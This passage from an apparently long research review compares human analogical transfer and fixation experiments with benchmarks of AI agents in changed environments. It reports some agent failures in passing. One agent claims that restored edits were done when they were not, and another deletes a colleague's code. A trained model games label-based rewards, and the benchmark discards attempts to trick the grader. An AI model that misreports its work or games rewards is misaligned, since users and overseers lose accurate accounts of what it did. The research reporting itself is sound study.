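The last two rows isolate retrieval. These participants memorised three stories for what they took to be a memory test and then tried the tumour problem. The only difference was that one group was told that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which story or how it might help. Both groups remembered the attack story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. People in the group without the hint therefore had the solution in memory, but few of them thought of using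 it. Three of the fifteen succeeded, but two of those gave only a partial solution and said that they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one person noticed the connection.

Comparing the parade story with the other story tests how well people can apply a solution without having to recall it. In the parade story, a dictator demands a parade that people can see and hear throughout the country, and the general again sends small groups down different roads. The solution is the same, but the reasons for it are different, because no mines threaten the soldiers and the general isn't trying to overcome anything. Everyone who read either story received the hint and could reread the story while working, so nobody had to rely on memory. The success rate was still 27 percentage points lower with the parade story, and about a quarter of those who read the other story also failed.

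Another experiment gives a rough idea of how common each failure is. Thirty-seven people memorised the attack story without any distracting stories, and some of them had already attempted the tumour problem. 43% had found the solution before they received a hint, and the total rose to 76% afterwards. About a third needed someone to point them to the story, and about a quarter never managed to use it.

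These were small groups of American students, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people with a hint did significantly better. Spontaneous transfer is also more common between problems that look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use one example as a guide to another, but that people draw on an earlier problem much less often when it comes from a different field.

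People can also carry over the wrong idea. Gick and Holyoak asked some participants to devise their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten later proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading it over time can't solve the doctor's problem, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Even a good analogy narrowed people's thinking. Without a story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, such as by shielding it, compared with only 2% of those who had read the attack story.

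People can forget to use a story they memorised minutes earlier, so an agent may have an abstraction even when it fails to apply it. But the surface changed far more in these experiments than in most tests of agents. The fortress story and the tumour problem have no objects in common, whereas Gu and colleagues only renamed the actions on a shopping site. People's failure to connect a war story with a medical problem therefore gives us little reason to think that an agent has the abstraction if it fails after such a small change.

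### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

A 1985 study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon is a closer human parallel to the disguised Blocksworld problems. In it, people solved versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi that had the same structure but different stories. The hardest version took up to sixteen times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, set out the rules of two of the disguised versions. Both have three monsters of different sizes, and each monster should end up with a globe of its own size. In the *Move* version, the monsters pass globes to one another:

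- Only one globe may move at a time.
- A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger one.
- A globe may not go to a monster that holds a larger one.

In the *Move* version, the monsters act as the pegs and the globes act as the disks, with large and small reversed. In the *Change* version, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's globe may change, and no globe may become the same size as one that a larger monster holds. Each monster with its globe acts as a disk, and the three possible sizes act as the pegs. Every legal move in one version corresponds to a legal move in the other, so the mapping between them is a homomorphism, as defined in the first section, that merges no states. People took about twice as long to solve *Change* as *Move*.

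Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to short-term memory. To check a move in the Move version, a solver compares two globes as they are, but in the Change version the solver must first imagine one globe at its new size. Their computer model of a solver holds about five items in working memory. A rule takes up three or four of those places in the Move version and four or five in the Change version, so a single Change rule can fill the memory before the solver has pictured any globes.

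The way people solved the puzzles supports this account. For most of the time they moved slowly and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Once they had the rules firmly in mind, they could plan two moves ahead and finished within about a minute. The story affected how long people took to master the rules, but this last stretch was about equally fast in all versions.

*A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) trained people on one version of the problem, called Move, and then gave them another, called Change. The training didn't help on their first attempt and clearly helped only by the third. Better tools helped more quickly. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the objects on a screen solved the Change version in half the time of those using pencil and paper. Like the agents in the previous section, they did better when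 they had to hold less in memory.

These results make GPT-4's failure on disguised problems look only somewhat less peculiar to machines. Mystery Blocksworld changes the words but not the logic of each check, whereas the Change version also makes each check harder to picture. The sixteenfold ratio therefore doesn't measure how much people depend on familiar words. People took longer with the disguised puzzles but could usually solve them, while GPT-4 solved almost no Mystery Blocksworld problems.

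### Water jars and a practised formula

In the examples so far, people mostly failed to use something they knew. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins studied the opposite mistake, in which people keep using a method they should drop. He called it the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental attitude or set.

His participants had three jars and had to measure out an exact amount of water. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then fill C twice:

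$$B-A-2C=127-21-2\times 3=100$$

After several problems with this solution, participants received others that looked the same:

| Jars A, B and C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Most people who had practised the formula also used it on the second and third problems, although people without the practice readily saw that 23 minus 3 is 20. The formula still gives the right answer there, so the habit only adds some extra pouring, like fetching the key in the corridor after someone has unlocked the door. In the last problem the formula fails, and many of the practised solvers found no solution, though the problem is easy for someone who hasn't practised the formula.

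The last row has the same form as the phone company's new rule about balances, except that people can check the sum before pouring any water.

A warning helped participants find the A + C solution. More than half did so after Luchins told them "Don't be blind," according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). He thought habits were useful in general but dangerous once "the habit masters the individual". Crooks and McNeil, in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the number of practice problems and found that more practice did more harm, although Luchins had believed that the amount made no difference. Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, in *Einstellung defused*, found that people working with real jars of water were less likely to get stuck on the practised formula.

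### Comparison, expertise and analogies at work

All these experiments made transfer difficult. Most participants were beginners, had seen only one earlier example or one kind of example, and had no reason to expect a connection to the new problem. People transfer what they know much more readily when they are better prepared.

In a second series of experiments, reported in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to make the single story more useful. Asking people to summarise it, stating its principle or adding a diagram didn't help much. People did better when they read two stories with the same solution and described how the stories were alike. Many then wrote down a *schema*, a general pattern of a problem and its solution, such as "if one large force can't get through, send several small ones from different sides". The better the schema, the more likely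 the person was to solve the tumour problem. The stated principle and the diagram also helped when people read two stories.

Comparison also helps outside puzzles. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson reported in 2003 that beginners learning to negotiate were more likely to use a strategy in a new case if they had compared two examples of it than if they had studied the same examples separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) reviewed such studies and called comparison during learning the best-established way to promote transfer based on shared relations. Comparison makes the common structure easier to notice, and people who study cases one at a time tend not to compare them unprompted.

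So people may fail with one story partly because a single example reveals so little. Someone who has read only about the fortress can't tell whether the roads, the mines or the general's rank matters to the solution. Reading a tumour story as well rules out most of these details. The phone company's records lack this kind of contrast because every customer in them had paid.

In 1981, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked advanced physics students and beginners to sort textbook problems into groups. The beginners tended to put inclined-plane problems in one group and spring problems in another. The advanced students grouped problems by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy, even when one involved a plane and another a spring. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* treats this difference as well documented and notes that solving a problem often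 depends on representing it as an expert would.

Expertise shows that people can learn to see past surface resemblance. But it also narrows the contrast with machines, because the advanced students needed years of physics to see the principle first. On Chollet's measure, that experience counts against them. Their skill in physics also doesn't show that they recognise structure in every field. A physicist who sorts mechanics problems perfectly may still miss the connection between the general's problem and the doctor's.

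A different reply is that laboratory tasks hide an ability people use every day. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories during the 1990s and found that the scientists drew analogies constantly. In later experiments, he and Isabelle Blanchette asked people to come up with their own analogies for a political problem, such as a government's budget deficit. Most of the analogies came from outside politics and finance and shared the problem's structure. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Cushen, 2012) reports that people widely believe analogy drives creative thinking, yet laboratory studies have found little evidence that people draw analogies spontaneously.

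The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. An observer in a laboratory meeting hears the analogies scientists make but can't count the useful ones they miss. Gick and Holyoak knew which story each person had memorised, so they could count the misses. Thinking of any analogy is also much easier than thinking of one particular story, because a person can choose from everything they remember. And the biologists mostly compared their results with other genes and organisms, which are similar in appearance as well as in how they work. Dunbar's work shows that people can use structure to find analogies, but not that they reliably find the one they need.

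### Fixation tests on language models

If agents have the same weakness as people, they should make the same mistakes on the same problems. Researchers have begun to test this. Most of the tests examine habits that a model acquired in training, whereas Luchins's participants acquired theirs a few minutes before the test.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes the experiment most similar to the water jar one. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues gave three models six long sums and six with a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so the solver only has to add 5 and 9. A model with a mental set should take more steps on the shortcut problems after practising the long ones, but the order made no difference. When asked to reason step by step, all three models averaged three steps whichever kind came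 first. Haq and colleagues attribute the extra steps to a mental set, but the request to reason step by step explains them better. The experiment used only six problems of each kind and models from 2024, so it doesn't settle whether models develop mental sets.

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) tested models on puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort sixteen clues into four groups and some clues seem to belong in more than one. The models did much worse than people, but those models are now several generations old.

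Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared nine newer models with 100 people. One of their riddles describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday. Thirty riddles and their altered versions gave these results:

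| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on real riddles | 84.9% | 50.5% |
| Correct on altered riddles | 50.7% | 80.5% |
| Looked for a trick in real riddles | 82.7% | 63.3% |
| Looked for a trick in altered riddles | 49.7% | 11.6% |

The last two rows are better evidence of people's greater flexibility than the accuracy figures are. People looked for a trick about 52 percentage points less often when there was none, and the models only 33 points less often. The accuracy figures alone would not be enough, because someone who took every question literally would also do badly on real riddles and well on altered ones.

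The comparison between people and models was uneven, though, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. When given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could complete up to 43% of the set almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This closely resembles Luchins's result, with training in place of the practice problems. A fairer comparison would teach people the thirty riddles before giving them the altered ones, and they might well do worse than 80.5%.

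The models also answered without extended reasoning, and their results varied considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model treated more than a third of them as trick questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance also dropped little when Corrêa and colleagues renamed everything in their planning problems.

Medicine offers a more serious example. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, wrote 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the symptoms that distinguish two similar diseases, so that the correct diagnosis changes. Chen and colleagues then calculated a *bias trap rate*:

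$$\frac{\text{pairs where the model is right on the first case and repeats that diagnosis on the second}}{\text{pairs where the model is right on the first case}}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 first cases right and repeats its diagnosis in 20 of those pairs, the rate is 25%. Counting only the pairs in which the model solved the first case keeps ignorance from being mistaken for fixation. Among the 17 systems tested, the most advanced general models diagnosed the first cases well but often repeated those diagnoses when they no longer applied. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom. In others it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little, or explained it away to keep the familiar diagnosis.

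Most of the description still fits the old disease, so some hesitation would be reasonable. But four experienced physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them sound, so badly written cases probably don't account for most of the errors.

People and models therefore share a weakness, but the models' failures are closer to people's failures on Luchins's water jars than to those on the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak's participants usually failed because the useful story never came to mind, so a hint to use an earlier example would have helped most of them. In the riddles and the medical cases, the model seems to recall a familiar answer too readily and doesn't check whether it still fits, so the same hint could make it do worse.

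## Do agents notice a change and then revise their procedure?

The altered riddles and medical cases include the decisive detail, but an agent often has to discover such a detail by acting. For example, the phone company's agent may learn of the new rule about balances only when a cancellation fails. It then has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has changed, and do something different.

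Singh and colleagues tested this on command-line jobs such as summarising log files or starting a server.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Each task consists of an instruction, an environment (an isolated computer with its files and programs) and a grader, which is a program that checks the result. A random change to the environment might not affect the agent's procedure at all, or might make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection, which starts from procedures that are known to work. Suppose the task is to write a report to a directory called /workspace:

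1. GPT-5.5 attempts the task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted. The instruction doesn't promise that /workspace accepts new files, but the successful attempts relied on it.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes a change that makes the assumption false, and implements it by making the directory read-only. The instruction and the grader's criteria stay the same.
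4. GPT-5.5 also writes a solution for the changed environment, such as restoring write access before saving the report. AGNI keeps the change only if this solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
5. GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts, knowing nothing of the change. At least one has to succeed, every success has to show the agent dealing with the change, and AGNI discards the task if any attempt tries to trick the grader.

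The changes may affect what the agent observes, which commands it can use, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds. The final test has 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, drawn from three existing collections.

In a further version of the test, the instruction discloses the change but gives no advice about it. Let $P_{\text{novel}}$ be an agent's success rate on the changed tasks without this disclosure and $P_{\text{disc}}$ its rate with it. Two measures then show how much of the adaptation gap disclosure closes:

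$$\text{disclosure gain}=P_{\text{disc}}-P_{\text{novel}}$$

$$\text{recovery fraction}=\frac{\text{disclosure gain}}{\text{adaptation gap}}$$

On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the original tasks and 74.5% of the changed ones, an adaptation gap of 22.5 percentage points. If disclosure had raised its score on the changed tasks to, say, 90%, the disclosure gain would have been 15.5 points and the recovery fraction 69%.

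### The cost of a broken assumption

The table shows success rates before and after the change, in per cent.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
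| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on every set of changed tasks than on the originals. GPT-5.5's scores fell by 22.5, 21.5 and 9.1 points. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4 mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the changed ones.

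The adaptation gap can be misleading when models start from different success rates. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral Large 3 lost 14.3 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 12.0, but Mistral's loss was about two thirds of its original success rate, while DeepSeek's was less than a fifth.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4 mini's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. But Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

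AGNI selected changes that broke a known solution, so these losses don't show how often an ordinary software update would defeat an agent. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. But GPT-5.5 also invented the changes, attempted the tasks and judged the runs, so its blind spots could have affected every stage. This could have biased the comparison with other models in either direction, because AGNI targeted GPT-5.5's own assumptions, which made the test harder for it, but kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve, which made the test easier. The other models used the changed component in more than 90% of runs, so they usually encountered the same obstacles.

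### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

Telling agents about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss on Endless Terminals, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. Disclosure alerts agents to the change, but it also saves them from having to diagnose it and keeps them from building a plan on a false assumption, so the recovery is not proof that agents fail mostly because they don't notice the change. The remaining loss suggests that some of the changed tasks are harder.

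To find out where the agents went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed tasks and mark how far each agent got through three steps. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats what it sees as unexpected, *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the cause well enough to respond, and *revises* its procedure when it removes or gets round the obstacle with a different approach.

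| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok and GPT-5.5 recognised changes about equally often, but Grok was much less likely to find the cause and fix the problem. A revision counts only if it overcomes the obstacle, so some of the Grok runs not counted as revisions may have included new approaches that failed. Grok also ran without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort, so the difference may have as much to do with the settings as with the models. But extended reasoning can't be the only factor, because DeepSeek V4 Flash also ran without it and had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals.

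Grok repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After repeating it once, Grok repeated it again at the next step 45% of the time. These agents could see their failed attempts, unlike the guesser without a memory in the two-try example.

Revisions succeeded more often when they followed a diagnosis. Grok completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its procedure after a diagnosis, and 20% of the time when it revised without one. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 96% and 68%. The difference may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easier to deal with.

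Two runs by GPT-5.4 mini show how diagnosing a change can help an agent revise its procedure. The task was to start a server in the background, train a small statistical model and register it with the server. Agents usually start such a server with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI had installed a script that intercepted nohup and blocked it from starting the server. In one run, the agent read the log, identified nohup as the problem, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. It passed all three tests. In the other run, the agent kept trying launch commands that used nohup and failed all three tests.

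A change is harder to notice when no error message appears. In another task, agents had to count the lines containing words such as ERROR in some log files. AGNI had saved the logs in a different text encoding, which put an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4 mini treated the result as suspect, looked at the raw bytes, decoded the files and counted correctly. In one run, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the result as suspect, but it repeated the search and reported that the words weren't there.

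*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects faults into agents' tools and finds the same weakness, that agents respond more to error messages than to the content a tool returns. The damage from quiet faults is hard to measure, however, because even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, but the effects of corrupted data and changed formats were within this variation.

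An agent may correctly diagnose a problem and still fail to act on it. One task asked agents to restore lost edits to a website, including a biography that mentioned Stanford. AGNI had set up Git, which tracks versions of files, to reuse an earlier decision and keep the old biography. In one run, Kimi 2.6 recognised that Git had kept the old text. It then accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved, saved the old biography and said the edits were restored.

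Sometimes an agent's own notes contain the information it needs to adapt to a change. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents learn which function each tool name performs, and then some of the names change functions. Suppose that A used to search, B to pay and C to cancel. The agent calls A to search and finds that it now pays. Paying used to be B's function, so the agent should try B next. If B now cancels, it should try C. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a table of what it had learned that would often have let it find the right tool this way, but the table reduced its total number of actions only from 154.9 to 139.9.

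### Useful discoveries that agents ignore

A change can also make a task easier, as when someone has unlocked the door in the corridor. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case by leaving complete solutions where agents would find them. In the command-line and programming tasks, the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, it was a command that, according to its documentation, "returns the complete solution to this task".

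| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning. The AppWorld command appeared in 97.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, and the model called it in 0.5%.

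Agents that ignore a solution they come across don't usually seem to be rejecting it on purpose. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no mention of a suspected trap, and it found a stated preference for the model's own approach in at most 4.9% of cases on any set of tasks. On the programming tasks, the two models didn't mention the solution more than 96% of the time. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, and training against cheating could conceivably teach a model to pass over such solutions without comment. But such a habit can't easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 53% of runs, up from 37%, when a message asked it, just as it found the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant.

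With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B also used more of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, 46% at high effort compared with 18% at low effort. When given a special tool for editing files, the model completed more programming tasks but looked at the planted solution less often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editing tool start editing straight away and spend less effort examining their surroundings.

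Ignoring a ready-made solution is a milder failure than repeating a command that doesn't work, because the agent's own method may still succeed. The agents in AGNI's tasks had a much stronger reason to investigate, since their commands were failing. The experiment with ready-made solutions is better evidence of how agents treat information they weren't looking for, which is often the only sign that a rule has changed.

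### Tools that stop working during a session

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a classic psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ye's agents handled a long series of scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a bare failure message. At certain points, a different group started working instead, with no change to any name or description. Each session also branched into a version without this switch, so Ye could separate the switch's effect from the agent's usual habits.

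Ye's main score is the share of calls that go to the working group after each change, multiplied across all changes. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of three changes scores only 0.125.

GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, a low score that mostly reflects its habit of calling every tool. When the working group switched to one that had never worked before, it still completed 87% of requests, because it called the working tools along with the others. Even where the working group had stayed the same at the last branching point, only about half its calls went to that group. Calling every tool was a reasonable hedge, since failed calls carried no penalty and nobody had asked the agent to limit its calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a more serious problem. After the same switch, it called no working tool in 57% of turns and completed 39% of requests.

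Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction was not enough for the weaker models, with MiMo V2.5 rising only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. Each model ran only eight sessions under the new instruction, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the two stronger models could clearly follow the changes once they were told how.

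The grid game of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka combines several kinds of change. The conditions for moving can shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another cell every 50, and at step 100 its actions become less reliable or use more resources. The game's log announced some of the shifts. How much these changes contributed to the models' failures is hard to tell, because the agent's view was also limited and unreliable, and no version of the game removed only the changes. Successful games on the smallest grid were short, so most of them probably ended before step 100.

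Different models did best on different grid sizes, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute to how well each model's strategy suits the kind of uncertainty. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because each success rate comes from 50 games, which gives a rate of 50% a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

### Newer models

AGNI's tests didn't include any Claude or Gemini model, or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent agents on programming tasks that change while the agent is working. They let each agent work for a while and saved its history and files. They then resumed from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change, such as a colleague editing the code, a tool's interface changing or the user revising the goal.

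GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62.0% to 18.3%. Of the continuations Astra completed without the change, it also completed only about 30% with the change. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6, both much weaker models, did about as well on this measure, at 31% and 35%. Better programming ability apparently did little to make agents more robust to interruption.

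The grading was strict, however. An agent passed only if it met every applicable requirement for finishing the task, preserving everyone's valid work and obtaining up-to-date evidence for its decisions. Some failures would matter to any user. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wrote code that passed all 39 original tests but deleted an addition a colleague had just made. In other cases, an agent failed because it had not consulted a particular source again after an edit. All 17 systems scored zero on two kinds of change, outdated evidence and changes to tools or sessions, which suggests that the checks may have been at least partly responsible for the scores.

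Huang and colleagues then gave five of the systems three kinds of help, one after another: a notice of the change, a fresh view of the current state, and the removal of all dialogue from before the change. Together these raised the share of cases the systems got right both with and without the change by 6 to 9 points. Removing the old dialogue helped most in four of the five. Keeping the history greatly improved scores in ARC-AGI-3, where the rules of a game stay fixed, but in Huang and colleagues' tests some of the history was out of date, and agents did better without it.

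*Experience Rot* (2026) reports a more direct example, in which a detail of a tool changed without announcement after agents had used it successfully. Agents with that earlier experience failed most of their next tasks, while agents new to the tool mostly succeeded. In one case, the prompt included the tool's new definition, and an agent that hadn't done the earlier task read it and used the right field. Remembering how the tool used to work left agents worse off than having no memory of it, as the old note about cancelling accounts would for the phone company's agent.

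Some recent results are better. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn a hidden rule for choosing among four responses to cases from fields such as healthcare and finance. During the task, a new factor replaced one of those that mattered, and the effect of another was reversed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 out of 100 for identifying what had changed, GPT-6 Sol scored 48, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 10. Removing the change improved the accuracy of the eight models' choices by 6.2 points on average, but barely helped GPT-6 Sol. An agent can evidently do well without fully identifying a change, at least when the change is moderate and nearly right choices earn partial credit.

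Newer models are also good at recovering from mistakes they can see. In *LEAF* (2026), where agents control robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 50% of tasks on its first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. In 87% of its first-attempt successes, it made an error and repaired it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before Astra, failed 80% of the tasks even with three attempts. Astra still struggled with errors in its own understanding of the situation. When a task depended on judging an object's geometry correctly, it succeeded on its first attempt only 20% of the time.

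### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could improve adaptation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They also tried ECHO, which additionally trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The table gives the results on Endless Terminals. The last column is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on the originals.

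| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, with GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, with ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of other tasks, with GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| The same tasks in both versions, with GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
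| The same tasks in both versions, naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary training raised both success rates but widened the gap between them, which doesn't mean the model became less adaptable. With GRPO, the model still kept 20% of its success rate after the change, and the gap grew because its success rate without the change had risen. With ECHO, the share it kept almost doubled, perhaps because a model that can predict the terminal's output can more easily notice when the output is wrong.

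Training on changed environments improved adaptation much more, even though the total number of tasks was the same. Success on changed tasks rose from 11.1% to nearly 30%, and success on the original tasks did not fall. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5%. The gains were much smaller on TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned the kinds of change it tends to make.

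In the last version, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to an already trained model raised its success rate on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and using it throughout training raised the rate to 37.9%. Naming each action's purpose may lead the model to interpret the last result before acting again.

Rewarding the labels worked less well. One scheme gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure that the model had labelled as needing diagnosis or revision. The model then used one of those labels soon after 88.2% of its failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. Another scheme rewarded checking the final result, and the model checked much more often but formally ended the task in only 0.3% of runs.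 Combining rewards for exploring, checking and finishing gave a success rate of 38.8%, slightly better than no extra reward. All these schemes based the reward on labels and patterns of commands, which a model can produce without understanding what went wrong.

Engländer and colleagues had less success with imitation. They fine-tuned models on examples in which the agent began by investigating, files disappeared and later returned, or the agent had to recover from a bad situation. None of these made agents more likely to use the planted solutions. The researchers think the problem may be that in ordinary training trajectories, an expert looks for something, finds it and carries on. The expert is almost never surprised, so a model that imitates it sees few examples of revising a plan.

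## Do agents carry a learned rule to a new instance, or only the actions that worked?

An agent has to abandon its old procedure when the rule changes, even if the scene looks familiar, but keep it when only the names, characters or layout change. In the second case, an agent that remembers only which actions worked will have to start again, while one that has learned why they worked can keep using the procedure.

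### Twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* tests this with 20 text games that researchers at the National University of Singapore designed by hand. The player reads a description, chooses from a list of actions and sees what happens. The rules are hidden, and some contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, a game about office life, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't, so an agent can't do well just by recalling how offices normally work.

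The agent plays each game several times in a row and may carry information from one episode to the next, but its weights never change. Ten of the games are the same in every episode. In the other ten, which the researchers call re-shuffled, the bosses, guests or menus change between episodes but the core rule stays the same. As a control, agents also played one instance of each re-shuffled game ten times, which lets them improve simply by memorising the actions that worked.

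The researchers put all scores on a scale where 100 is a reference score, for most games the best possible one. They then fit a straight line to the scores over ten episodes:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1t+\epsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the average score in episode $t$ over three separate trials, and $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between that average and the line. The *learning slope*, $\beta_1$, is the number of points gained per episode. Most of the models ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents.

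| Model and harness | Slope, same instance | Slope, changing instances | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
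| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |

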